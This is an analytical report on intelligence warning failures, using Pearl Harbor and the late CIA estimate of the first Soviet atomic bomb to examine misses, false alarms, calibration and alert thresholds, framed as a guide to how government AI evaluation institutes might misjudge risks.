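# Underestimated threats in intelligence warning, and what they suggest about how AI institutes will err

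## What counts as an intelligence warning failure?

Intelligence agencies gather and interpret information about foreign dangers for their governments. One of their main duties is warning, which means telling decision makers about a danger early enough for them to act. Agencies sometimes raise an alarm about a danger that does not exist, and sometimes offer reassurance shortly before a disaster. People have long argued about which error is more typical. The question is now also relevant to AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes have short records, so people who want to predict their errors turn to the much longer record of the intelligence services.

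Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and other Western intelligence services relied too heavily on an unreliable defector for their picture of Iraqi weapons, and the weapons turned out not to exist. People who take this case as typical accuse security agencies of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports, and they expect AI institutes to do the same. Others start from Pearl Harbor, the October 1973 war and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and expect an institute to stay calm until it is too late. Both sides have chosen their reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, largely by how the cases ended.

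Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, found no commonly accepted definition of the term in the many case studies, and observed that most people associate it with surprise. That usage tends to leave out needless alarms, because they surprise nobody. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, complains that writers who declare that a warning process failed rarely state the standard they must be using. In this report, a warning failure occurs when an agency's judgement about a threat leaves decision makers wrongly prepared, whether they were caught off guard or prepared for something that was never coming.

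### The work of warning

Warning became a specialty in the United States in the late 1940s. Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, traces it in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when small groups of analysts began to list the steps that a hostile state would probably take before a war. They called these steps indicators, and a step that had happened was an indication. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 surprised the agencies, and within weeks an interagency group was meeting weekly to review such signs. It was soon named the Watch Committee and lasted 25 years. Grabo writes that analysts usually issue a series of reports that grow firmer as evidence builds up, and seldom one clear alarm. She also insists that a warning is worthless until the decision maker has heard it and found it convincing.

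Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's school of analysis, distinguishes strategic warning that a danger is growing from tactical warning of when, where and how it will strike. He compares this to a householder who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can fit better locks once burglaries in the area increase. A defender can have strategic warning without tactical warning. In 1944 the German army expected an Allied invasion of France and prepared for it, but the Normandy landings still surprised it. Much of the warning that governments want about new technology is strategic. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, want leaders to hear about a technology's likely emergence and unintended uses before its release, when they can still shape it.

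Analysts also distinguish what an adversary is able to do (capability) from what it means to do (intention). The US military's official dictionary, as quoted in a declassified CIA paper, defined enemy capabilities as the courses of action of which the enemy is physically capable and which would affect one's own mission. Satellites and agents can count tanks, but only a few people know what the adversary intends, and they may change their minds. In September 1962 American agencies judged in a special National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. An ordinary National Intelligence Estimate is the US agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a question. The agencies were wrong about Soviet intention because, as Davis explains, the analysts did not know how badly informed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was about the seriousness of American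 warnings against such a move.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a threat that was real but that the agency judged absent, unlikely, small or distant. A false alarm is a threat that the agency judged real, likely, large or near, and that was not. Statisticians call them false negatives and false positives. Setting the judgement against the outcome gives four boxes:

| | The threat was real | The threat was not real |
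|---|---|---|
| **Agency judged it real** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Agency judged it absent** | Miss | Correct reassurance |

Errors about a threat's size or timing fit the table only roughly. If an agency expects an adversary to have a weapon in five years and the adversary will have it next year, that counts as a miss, even though the agency never denied the threat.

The boxes also fill up at very different rates, because most feared attacks do not happen. An event's base rate is how often it occurs across all comparable cases, and a low base rate makes it easy to look accurate. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, repeats a joke about an official who served in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worriers brought him predictions of war every year, and he said that he denied them each time and was wrong only twice.

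Counting one forecast a year, the official was right in 46 years out of 48, or 96 per cent of the time, but he missed both world wars. Anyone who always predicts that a rare event won't happen will be right most of the time, even with no knowledge of the threat. A colleague who predicted war in ten of those years, including the two in which it came, would have raised eight false alarms and been right only 83 per cent of the time. Most governments would still have preferred the colleague. A high accuracy rate is therefore weak evidence of an agency's ability to warn unless we also know how it did in the few years that mattered.

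### Measuring the direction of error

The direction in which a body's errors fall on average, toward alarm or toward reassurance, is its lean. Where forecasts come with probabilities, lean has a simple formula:

**lean = mean forecast − observed frequency of the event**

Suppose an agency watches ten tense borders and puts the chance of attack at 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. The mean forecast is 20 per cent. Attacks follow on three of the ten borders, an observed frequency of 30 per cent. The lean is 20 minus 30, or −10 percentage points, which means the agency erred toward reassurance. If only one attack had followed, the lean would have been +10 points, toward alarm.

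A count of misses and false alarms in the four-box table can suggest the opposite bias from the probabilities behind it, as it does for the same ten forecasts. Sorting probabilities into the boxes requires a cut-off, and *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) counts anything above 50 per cent as a prediction that the event will happen. None of the ten forecasts is above 50 per cent and there was one attack, so the table records one miss and no false alarms, which looks like complacency. The formula, however, shows that the agency overstated the danger on average.

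A lean of zero doesn't prove skill either. If two attacks had followed, the mean forecast would have matched the frequency exactly, even if both had come on the borders rated at 5 per cent. Catching that kind of error requires checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an agency is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events it rates at 20 per cent should happen. Ten forecasts are also far too few to establish a lean. Even if every probability in the example had been exactly right and the borders had been independent of one another, chance alone would have produced three or more attacks a little under a third of the time.

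Published studies rarely report lean in this form. Mandel and Barnes, who scored forecasts by a Canadian government unit, use the squared gap between the mean forecast and the base rate, which shows the size of the gap but not its direction. The unit's forecasts also cover events of every sort. One gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months, where a higher number would have meant more alarm. Another gave a 9-in-10 chance that distrust would keep a country and an armed group, identified only as X and Y, from forming a closer alliance, where a high number may well be reassuring. Measuring an agency's lean on threats would require restating each forecast as the probability of the harmful outcome.

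### Wrong beliefs, low thresholds and ignored warnings

Lean concerns what an agency believes. In public debate about warning failures, people tend to confuse this with how readily the agency raises an alarm and how leaders respond.

Grabo writes that in early December 1941, a judgement that there was even a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet. Dispersing ships does much less harm than losing them, so a commander might sensibly act on a low probability. But if the estimates are sound, a commander who acts every time the chance is 10 per cent will, on average, move the fleet nine times without an attack for each time one comes. A critic who counts alarms would accuse the analysts of exaggerating, even though their forecasts were unbiased. Many false alarms are therefore weak evidence that analysts overestimated the threat,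 unless the agency also stated probabilities that were too high.

A correct warning that leaders ignore is a separate kind of case. American intelligence analysts predicted in a 1990 estimate that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence. Gomez notes that the estimate had no apparent effect on policy and that officials seemed surprised when the violence began. In the months before February 2022, the United States told its allies that Russia might invade Ukraine. The French and German governments were not persuaded, which Ikani attributes partly to their memory of Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

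Scholars disagree about whether to blame the agencies in such cases. Betts argued in 1978 that the major failures came mainly from leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and he concluded that intelligence failure and policy failure cannot be separated. Gomez thinks they can be, because policymakers are free to disregard an assessment and he does not see how their inaction becomes the analysts' failure. Ikani would grade the analysis, its passage through the bureaucracy and its political reception separately, on a scale from full success to complete failure. Separate grades are more useful than a single verdict for predicting how an agency will err. Betts may well be right about governments as a whole, but a minister's refusal to listen is not evidence that the analysts underestimated anything. The analysts can still be partly to blame. If they were so vague or hesitant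 that no reader could have recognized the warning, they failed by Grabo's standard even though their forecast was right.

### Hindsight and the choice of famous cases

After an attack, the reports that pointed to it stand out from the thousands that pointed elsewhere. The result is what psychologists call hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Grabo adds that investigators also have more material and more time than the analysts did. During a crisis, some reports reach the wrong desk and foreign newspapers go untranslated, while investigators can read all of it later. Their account is more accurate than anything the analysts could have written at the time, so it is a poor standard for judging them. Hindsight can also make an agency's record look better than it was, and Davis allows for this when he weighs officials' recollections of having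 seen a dramatic event coming.

Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, cautions that a judgement that proved wrong was not necessarily unreasonable, and refers readers to a study of the Iraq case. Whether a judgement was threat inflation depends on the evidence available at the time. The judgement about Iraqi weapons was certainly a false alarm, but it was threat inflation only if the evidence in 2002 supported less than the agencies concluded. One cannot establish that from the empty weapons sites found later.

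The outcome also determines which cases people study. Legislatures appoint commissions after disasters, but "a non-event attracts no attention," as Grabo puts it. The landmark cases that Ikani lists from the academic literature are all surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war, the Falklands in 1982 and 11 September. Introducing a podcast with Betts, the editors of War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, write that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones. They give no count, and secrecy would make one hard to produce. False alarms do get inquiries when a government has acted on them with serious consequences, as with Iraq, but a needless alert that ends after a week prompts no inquiry.

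Successful warnings can also go unrecognized because they look like errors. Betts cites the political scientist Avi Shlaim for the case of an attacker who calls off the plan because surprise is gone. The analysts were right, but their prediction didn't come true. Delay has a similar effect. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Grabo points out that the warnings reaching the Dutch, some of them from the deputy head of German military intelligence, were valid when issued. Judged only by their dates, they would all count as false alarms. The famous cases therefore overstate misses, while simply checking predictions against events overstates false alarms to some unknown degree.

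The obvious remedy is to score every judgement, not just the famous ones, but agencies seldom do this. Mandel and Barnes say this is because analysts rarely attach numbers to their forecasts, many resist doing so, and their organisations do not routinely record how the forecast events turned out. They suggest there may also be some apprehension about what a scorecard would reveal.

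## Why was Pearl Harbor a surprise when war was expected?

At 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, 7 December 1941, more than 300 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the Hawaiian island of Oahu, where the US Pacific Fleet lay in Pearl Harbor. In under two hours, the attack caused 3,435 American casualties and destroyed or badly damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships, according to the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), a congressional inquiry. Japan lost 29 aircraft, five midget submarines and fewer than 100 men. Ten days earlier, the US Navy Department had told its Pacific commanders to expect a Japanese attack within days. The commanders had strategic warning, but they and their superiors in Washington misjudged where and how Japan would strike.

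### What Washington and Hawaii knew

The best information came from codebreaking. In September 1940 US Army cryptanalysts broke the machine cipher that Japan used for its most secret diplomatic messages, which the Americans called PURPLE. The historian David Kahn writes in a 1991 article, now on HistoryNet, that by late 1941 the Army and Navy were translating 50 to 75 Japanese messages a day under the cover name Magic, and solved most PURPLE messages within hours. He adds that they could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in the main naval code. Washington therefore knew very little about what Tokyo told its fleet.

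The diplomatic messages made war look close. On 22 November the Japanese foreign minister told his ambassador in Washington that the negotiations had to succeed by the 29th, after which events would proceed automatically. On 2 December Tokyo ordered its embassies and consulates in several capitals to destroy most of their codes. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the congressional findings by the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, reports that Army and Navy experts later testified overwhelmingly that this order meant war.

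Some officials were calmer. Ford (1991), in *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating*, quotes a paper of 27 November by Stanley Hornbeck, one of the State Department's chief experts on East Asia. Hornbeck gave odds of five to one against war by 15 December, three to one against war by 15 January, and even odds of war by 1 March. These are probabilities of about 17, 25 and 50 per cent, so even he thought war was as likely as not within about three months.

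Japan's aircraft carriers were harder to follow. Navy listening stations in Hawaii and the Philippines tracked Japanese warships by their call signs and the direction of their transmissions, without having to read the messages. The historian Richard Frank writes in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* (2021) that the listeners lost track of the carriers after 17 November. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its call signs after only one month instead of the usual six. The next day the fleet intelligence officer told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, that he had no reliable information on four of the carriers. Kimmel accepted the Navy's estimate that they were probably in home waters. He had some reason to accept it. Kahn points out that the carriers had also fallen silent in February and July 1941, and both times the Americans had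 correctly guessed that they were near Japan.

### The warnings of 27 November

On 27 November, the Navy Department sent its commanders a message and told them to consider it a war warning. The message, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University, listed the places where the Navy expected a landing: the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the narrow strip of land leading down to Malaya) or possibly Borneo. The list did not include Hawaii. The Navy ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment" and left the commanders to decide what that was.

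The War Department sent its own warning to Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army forces in Hawaii and was responsible for protecting the fleet in harbour. Short replied that he was preparing against internal revolt or subversion, and nobody in Washington questioned his reply. He had his aircraft lined up in rows to guard them against saboteurs. His anti-aircraft guns were not deployed or had their ammunition locked away, and his radar stations operated for limited hours.

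Kimmel and Short each relied on precautions that the other was not taking. Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols around the island, and Kimmel assumed the Army had put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. Neither man commanded the other, and for security reasons Kimmel never told Short that the Japanese carriers were missing. As the Japanese approached from the north, they used radio signals from the American patrol planes to plot their positions, and found them all southwest of Oahu.

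Some American officials and commanders had imagined such an attack. In January 1941 Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote to the Secretary of War that a conflict with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. In the letter, as quoted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, Knox ranked the dangers by importance and probability, with bombing from the air first, torpedo planes second and sabotage third. Kimmel and Short received copies. In March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, considered in a joint study an air attack that might come without any warning from intelligence.

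By the autumn most senior officers in Hawaii thought the danger was remote. Ford reports that Kimmel's war plans officer assured him there would "never" be an air attack on Pearl Harbor. One reason was that the Navy assumed Japanese torpedoes, like American ones, needed deeper water than the harbour had. In February Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, had turned down Kimmel's request for anti-torpedo nets on those grounds. This misjudgement of Japanese capability made the question of Japanese intention seem less urgent than it was.

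### The last hours

On the morning of the attack, the defenders received tactical warnings but did not act on them in time. At about 3:20 a minesweeper near the harbour entrance reported a periscope to the destroyer USS *Ward*, which searched and found nothing. Three hours later the *Ward* found a midget submarine, sank it, and radioed that it had attacked a submarine in the defensive area. A watch officer had the report by 7:12, according to *Time*. The duty officer at fleet headquarters asked for confirmation before raising the alarm.

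At 7:02 two privates at the Opana radar station, in the north of the island, saw their largest echo ever. They telephoned the information centre, where the officer who took the call was present only for training. He remembered that American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland on roughly the same bearing, and took no action. Only about a dozen bombers were due, and the echo meant at least 50 aircraft, but neither he nor the privates mentioned these numbers. Frank estimates that a working information centre could have sounded the alarm at least 20 minutes before the first bombs. That would have given battleship crews the eight to ten minutes they needed to reach their stations and close the watertight doors, though the Army's fighters and guns would probably still have been too late.

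Washington also tried to send a final warning that morning. The Army's radio circuits to Hawaii were down, so the officer responsible sent the message by Western Union, a commercial telegraph company, although the Navy's circuits were working.

### Signals and noise

The most influential explanation of why so many clues failed to produce the right expectation comes from *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962). Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, rejected both criminal negligence by the commanders and a plot by President Roosevelt as explanations. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from radio engineering. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of other evidence that points elsewhere or means nothing. In 1941, the signals that are recognizable in hindsight were mixed with reports suggesting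 that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had the relevant material but lost it in "a plethora of irrelevant" reports.

The consular messages illustrate her point. Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into smaller areas and report which ships were in each, a request that now looks like preparation for bombing. But Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many ports. Between 1 August and 6 December, American codebreakers solved 59 such messages about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. American officers thought the request reflected Japanese thoroughness or a wish to send shorter telegrams.

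Earlier false alarms made later warnings less convincing. Washington had sent several vaguely worded alerts during 1941, and Short testified in 1944 that they had made an immediate war seem less likely to him. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who headed the Far East section of Army intelligence, predicted from Magic that fighting would begin on 30 November. His reputation suffered when it didn't, though the attack came a week later.

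People also fitted new evidence to what they already expected. On 6 December the FBI gave Army and Navy intelligence in Hawaii the transcript of a telephone call in which a caller from Japan asked someone in Honolulu about aircraft flights, searchlights and the number of ships in harbour. The Navy set it aside for its linguists to study, and Kimmel saw it only after the attack. An assistant intelligence officer brought it to Short that evening, but Short and his intelligence chief thought the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious."

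Secrecy then kept people from putting the intelligence together. Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that the Americans were reading its messages, so Washington limited Magic to a handful of people. Couriers carried each day's selection in locked briefcases to the President and a few others, waited while they read it, and then burned the recipients' copies. Short was not cleared to see Magic. For four months, until late November, Washington sent Kimmel no PURPLE messages, and Stark wrongly believed that Kimmel could decode them himself.

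To explore whether sharing intelligence would have been enough, Ford wrote a fictional intelligence estimate dated 4 December 1941. Every alarming item in it was something that some American officer had really known. Most of the agencies in the estimate still judge an attack on American targets unlikely, while a minority gives at least an even chance of attacks on the Philippines and Hawaii. They all agree to send an urgent alert anyway, because the damage would be so great. This is weak evidence, because Ford already knew what had happened, but it suggests that combining the information would have increased worry without producing a confident prediction.

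In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure cumulative, widespread and "drearily familiar" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He thought governments were at less risk from misreading signals than from "a poverty of expectations," a habit of worrying about a few dangers because they were familiar rather than likely. His point differs somewhat from Wohlstetter's, because an agency could filter out all the noise and still miss an attack it had stopped considering.

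### Was there anything to find?

Kahn thinks Wohlstetter was wrong, because "there were no true signals." Japan never sent anyone a message that mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The ambassadors in Washington did not know of the plan, and the ships of the strike force never received it by radio. In Kahn's view, better analysis of the available messages could not have revealed the plan. The United States would have needed something it did not have, such as a spy near the top of the Japanese government, regular flights over Japan, or enough intercepted traffic to break the naval code.

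A retired analyst, Fred Parker, later went through naval messages that the Americans had intercepted in 1941 but solved only after the attack. One placed a tanker on what became the strike force's route home, and another contained a coded reference to 8 December, the date of the attack in Japan. Parker believes the messages would have pointed to Pearl Harbor if they had been solved in time. Kahn dismisses this as hindsight, though the messages fit his own argument that the best evidence was in a code the Americans could not yet read.

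Kahn's claim is too strong if a signal means any evidence that raises the probability of a particular danger. By that definition, the request to divide up the harbour was a weak signal and the radar echo was a very strong one. His claim about prediction is better supported, because nothing that Washington could read before 7 December came close to establishing the target.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compares failures with successes and finds that preventing a surprise takes precise tactical intelligence and decision makers who are receptive to it. He too doubts that more imagination or cleverer analysis is the cure. E-International Relations' *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater*, citing his book, reports that most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor were strategic. Six months later, American codebreakers had broken enough of the Japanese naval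 code to learn that Japan would attack Midway Island, and commanders used the warning to surprise the Japanese. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) puts more weight on how warnings were received, because before Pearl Harbor everyone seemed to believe that someone else had the whole picture and would respond, whereas at Midway the analysts knew exactly whom to warn. Both the intelligence and its reception had improved by Midway, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

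Other writers blame the American view of Japan. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, a declassified CIA article, points to national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Much evidence supports this. Before late 1941, American officers in East Asia had sent accurate reports on the Zero fighter and a new long torpedo, but Ford writes that Navy headquarters disregarded them because it thought such weapons were beyond Japanese ability. Respected authors wrote that the Japanese were poor pilots because of their anatomy or upbringing. Many officials also thought Japan would not attack a country so much stronger than itself. Record, a strategist who has studied Japan's decision to attack, argues that it must be weighed against the alternatives, which were economic suffocation or giving up the empire on the Asian mainland. A better spy network would not necessarily have corrected these American beliefs, since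 the Navy dismissed good reports it already had.

### When should an analyst have raised the alarm?

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) quantify the problem in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. They imagine an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division who, from 27 November, asks every twelve hours where the Japanese carriers are going and whether to issue an alert. In their model, the carriers have six possible targets and orders either to attack at once or to take their time.

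The analyst begins with a prior, the probability given to each target before the latest evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated the priors from American documents of the time, then updated them for two developments in late November: the breakdown of the negotiations and a report that Japan was assembling two naval task forces.

| Target of the carriers | Prior (%) | After the two developments (%) |
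|---|---|---|
| Manila Bay | 55.3 | 85.5 |
| Oahu | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Thailand | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Kuril Islands | 14.5 | 0.1 |
| Borneo | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Singapore or Kra | 2.5 | 1.2 |

On these figures, the chance that the carriers would attack American forces was about 95 per cent. But the real analysts kept naming Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies as the most likely Japanese targets.

Next comes the radio silence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, can be written as:

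**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first theory is true ÷ chance of it if the second is true)**

Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of hearing no radio traffic from the carriers in a half-day at 0.8 if they were in home waters or far out in the Pacific, 0.5 if they were near one of the targets, and 0.2 if they were near the Chinese coast or Japan's island bases to the south, where American analysts expected a lot of traffic. Each silent half-day multiplies the odds that the carriers are in mid-ocean rather than near the Philippines by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. The odds initially favored Manila over Oahu by nine to one, so five silent half-days at that rate would have made Oahu the more likely target.

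The shift in the model is much slower, because silence is just as likely in port as in mid-ocean. If the carriers had been hurrying to Manila, they would soon have been close to it and probably audible. As the silence continued, the two main explanations left were that they were heading for Manila without haste and might still be at home, or that they were already on their way to Oahu. The Office of Naval Intelligence considered only the first. Even so, the model never makes an attack on Oahu look likely. On 5 December it puts the chance of one within four days at about half a per cent, and on 6 December it puts the chance within seven days at 2.5 per cent. Both are well below the 10 per cent that Grabo thought would have been enough to disperse the fleet.

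The model nevertheless recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December. The reason is the alert threshold, the probability above which it pays to raise an alarm. In its simplest form:

**alert threshold = cost of the alert ÷ loss that the alert prevents**

Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a successful strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so an alert is justified once the probability of such a strike exceeds one in 100,000. They assume that the fleet needs two days' notice, and they discount later losses by 1.5 per cent a day because the American commanders wanted time to prepare. The model therefore delays the alert until 2 December, when waiting any longer becomes too risky. Copple (2024) also uses Pearl Harbor in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, and reaches a compatible conclusion without the mathematics, that planners should not count on unambiguous warning.

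How much the date proves depends on the assumed costs of an alert and an attack, which Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge rest only on their own sense of history. They searched the official papers and found no comparison of the two. They report that small changes to the cost of an alert matter little. But if an alert had cost a hundredth of the loss from an attack, the threshold for calling one would have been 1 per cent, and the half-per-cent risk on 5 December, the last day that allowed two days' notice, would not have justified an alert.

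The model also assumes that war is certain, so an alert can be premature but never false. That was a fair assumption in December 1941, but it means the model cannot show how many needless alerts the same rule would have produced in calmer years. With a threshold of one in 100,000, there would probably have been a great many.

The model's other assumptions repeat some of the errors of 1941. It assumes that the carriers would attack one target at a time, as naval intelligence expected, but Japan struck several places almost at once with different forces. It also starts from an Army list of Japanese objectives that did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because other reports cautioned that Japan might act "unpredictably," and in one of them the word clearly meant an attack on the Pacific Fleet. Although Bayes' rule can slowly correct a low prior, it applies only to targets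 the analyst has included, so without that addition the model could not have produced an alert for Oahu however long the radio silence lasted.

### Alarm about one danger, reassurance about another

It is hard to say whether the American authorities of 1941 tended to overestimate or underestimate threats. They expected a Japanese offensive in Southeast Asia and feared an attack on the Philippines, and Japan did both. In Hawaii, the Army command prepared for sabotage that never occurred, and the Army and the Navy both missed the air attack. Someone scoring that week could record a correct warning, a false alarm or a miss, depending on which threat they looked at.

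Even correctly expecting an attack did not guarantee readiness. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the US forces in the Philippines, heard about Pearl Harbor hours before the Japanese attacked his forces. They still caught his aircraft on the ground and destroyed three-quarters of the fighters and half the bombers, according to a 1983 article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

In Hawaii, Short parked his aircraft in rows to make them easier to guard against saboteurs, which also made them easier to bomb. In his January letter, which Short had received, Knox had ranked sabotage below both forms of air attack and judged the existing defences satisfactory against every danger on the list except those two.

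## Why did American analysts expect the Soviet bomb four years late?

After the Second World War, the US government created the Office of Reports and Estimates to combine what its separate departments knew, because officials blamed Pearl Harbor partly on departments not sharing information. The office began in the Central Intelligence Group and moved to the CIA in 1947. From July 1948, it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The CIA broke up the office in late 1950, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that the office's critics put the missed forecast first among their specific complaints.

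The agencies were sure that a Soviet bomb was coming but misjudged how soon, which makes this case the closest historical match to forecasting when a technology will arrive.

### How the estimate changed

| Date of the estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
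| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July and August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The first version was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons that warned such projections were "at best educated guesswork." As Steury observes, the later versions became more precise and less accurate. The middle of the 1946 range was about January 1952, almost two and a half years after the real test, while mid-1953 was nearly four years after it. Even the earliest dates were too late, by four months for the start of the 1946 range and sixteen months for the 1951 limit.

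The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman the third version. In it, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, told him that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible." Hillenkoetter gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration, but a reader would probably not have planned for a bomb in 1949.

The office repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. It repeated them again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, in a memorandum that the CIA (1994) later published. By then Hillenkoetter had already told Truman that an atomic explosion might explain radioactive air over the Pacific. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, attributes the repetition to the office's isolation from scientific intelligence.

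It is fairer to count these reports as one miss than as five or more, because each version reused most of the previous version's assumptions.

### Uranium and the American yardstick

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts turned instead to what they thought they could measure, above all uranium.

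The United States and Britain had gained control of most high-grade uranium ore outside the Soviet Union and restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. High-grade ore was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts concluded from prewar geological surveys that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviet programme back. They had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Ural Mountains that the Soviets were already mining by 1946. These deposits were poorer than the American supplies but good enough for a bomb.

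In June 1947 the analysts calculated the earliest date the Soviet Union could have a bomb. They judged that it had at most a small pilot reactor and assumed that it would advance from there at the American pace. The United States had taken 31 months to get from its pilot reactor in December 1942 to its first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit."

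Steury blames much of the failure on judging Soviet progress by the American bomb project. Unlike the Americans, the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb could work, and they had help from spies, captured German scientists and published American reports. But the worst-case calculation was off by only four months. Assuming that the Soviet Union would probably be slower than the United States did more harm, because each allowance for Soviet difficulties moved the expected date further from the true one.

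### Low expectations of Soviet industry

Much of the official pessimism about Soviet industry came from American businessmen. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, consulted them in May and June 1945. An official of the chemical company DuPont recalled that Soviet mechanics at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death." He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for American bombs.

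Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse estimated that they would need at least three years to build a plant that separated uranium with magnets, if German technicians helped. The vice president of Union Carbide thought a gas diffusion plant, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, would take them at least ten years without American knowledge.

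Groves predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years, far longer than any of these figures. The Soviets chose plutonium for their first bomb and tested it a little over four years after Carpenter spoke, so his lower figure was close, although it covered only the plant. Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary will do things the way you would.

Carpenter's condition about the plans mattered because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Burr writes that their information saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so the spying can explain at most about half of the four-year error. American analysts didn't know how much the Soviets had obtained. In July 1950, months after the arrest of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, CIA analysts still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spying.

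### The calcium from Bitterfeld

Some of the best evidence against the estimate came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Distilled calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from ore, and Steury writes that so much of it could only have a nuclear use. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

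In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to point to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because they believed the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to supply them. They could just as well have concluded that it had more uranium than they thought. The next month, a source in the plant provided shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German scientists were making uranium metal, but the analysts still did not change their estimate.

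Henry Lowenhaupt, an agency scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts from a scientific background were not used to relying on secret sources. The geological figures looked like hard data, but they came from an incomplete survey of a very large country.

By July 1948 the CIA had accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could build and moved the earliest date for the first one from 1951 to mid-1950. But it kept 1953 as the likely year, even though the supposed uranium shortage had been one of the main reasons for expecting a long delay. After the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the estimates of Soviet uranium supply had rested "entirely on geologic reasoning."

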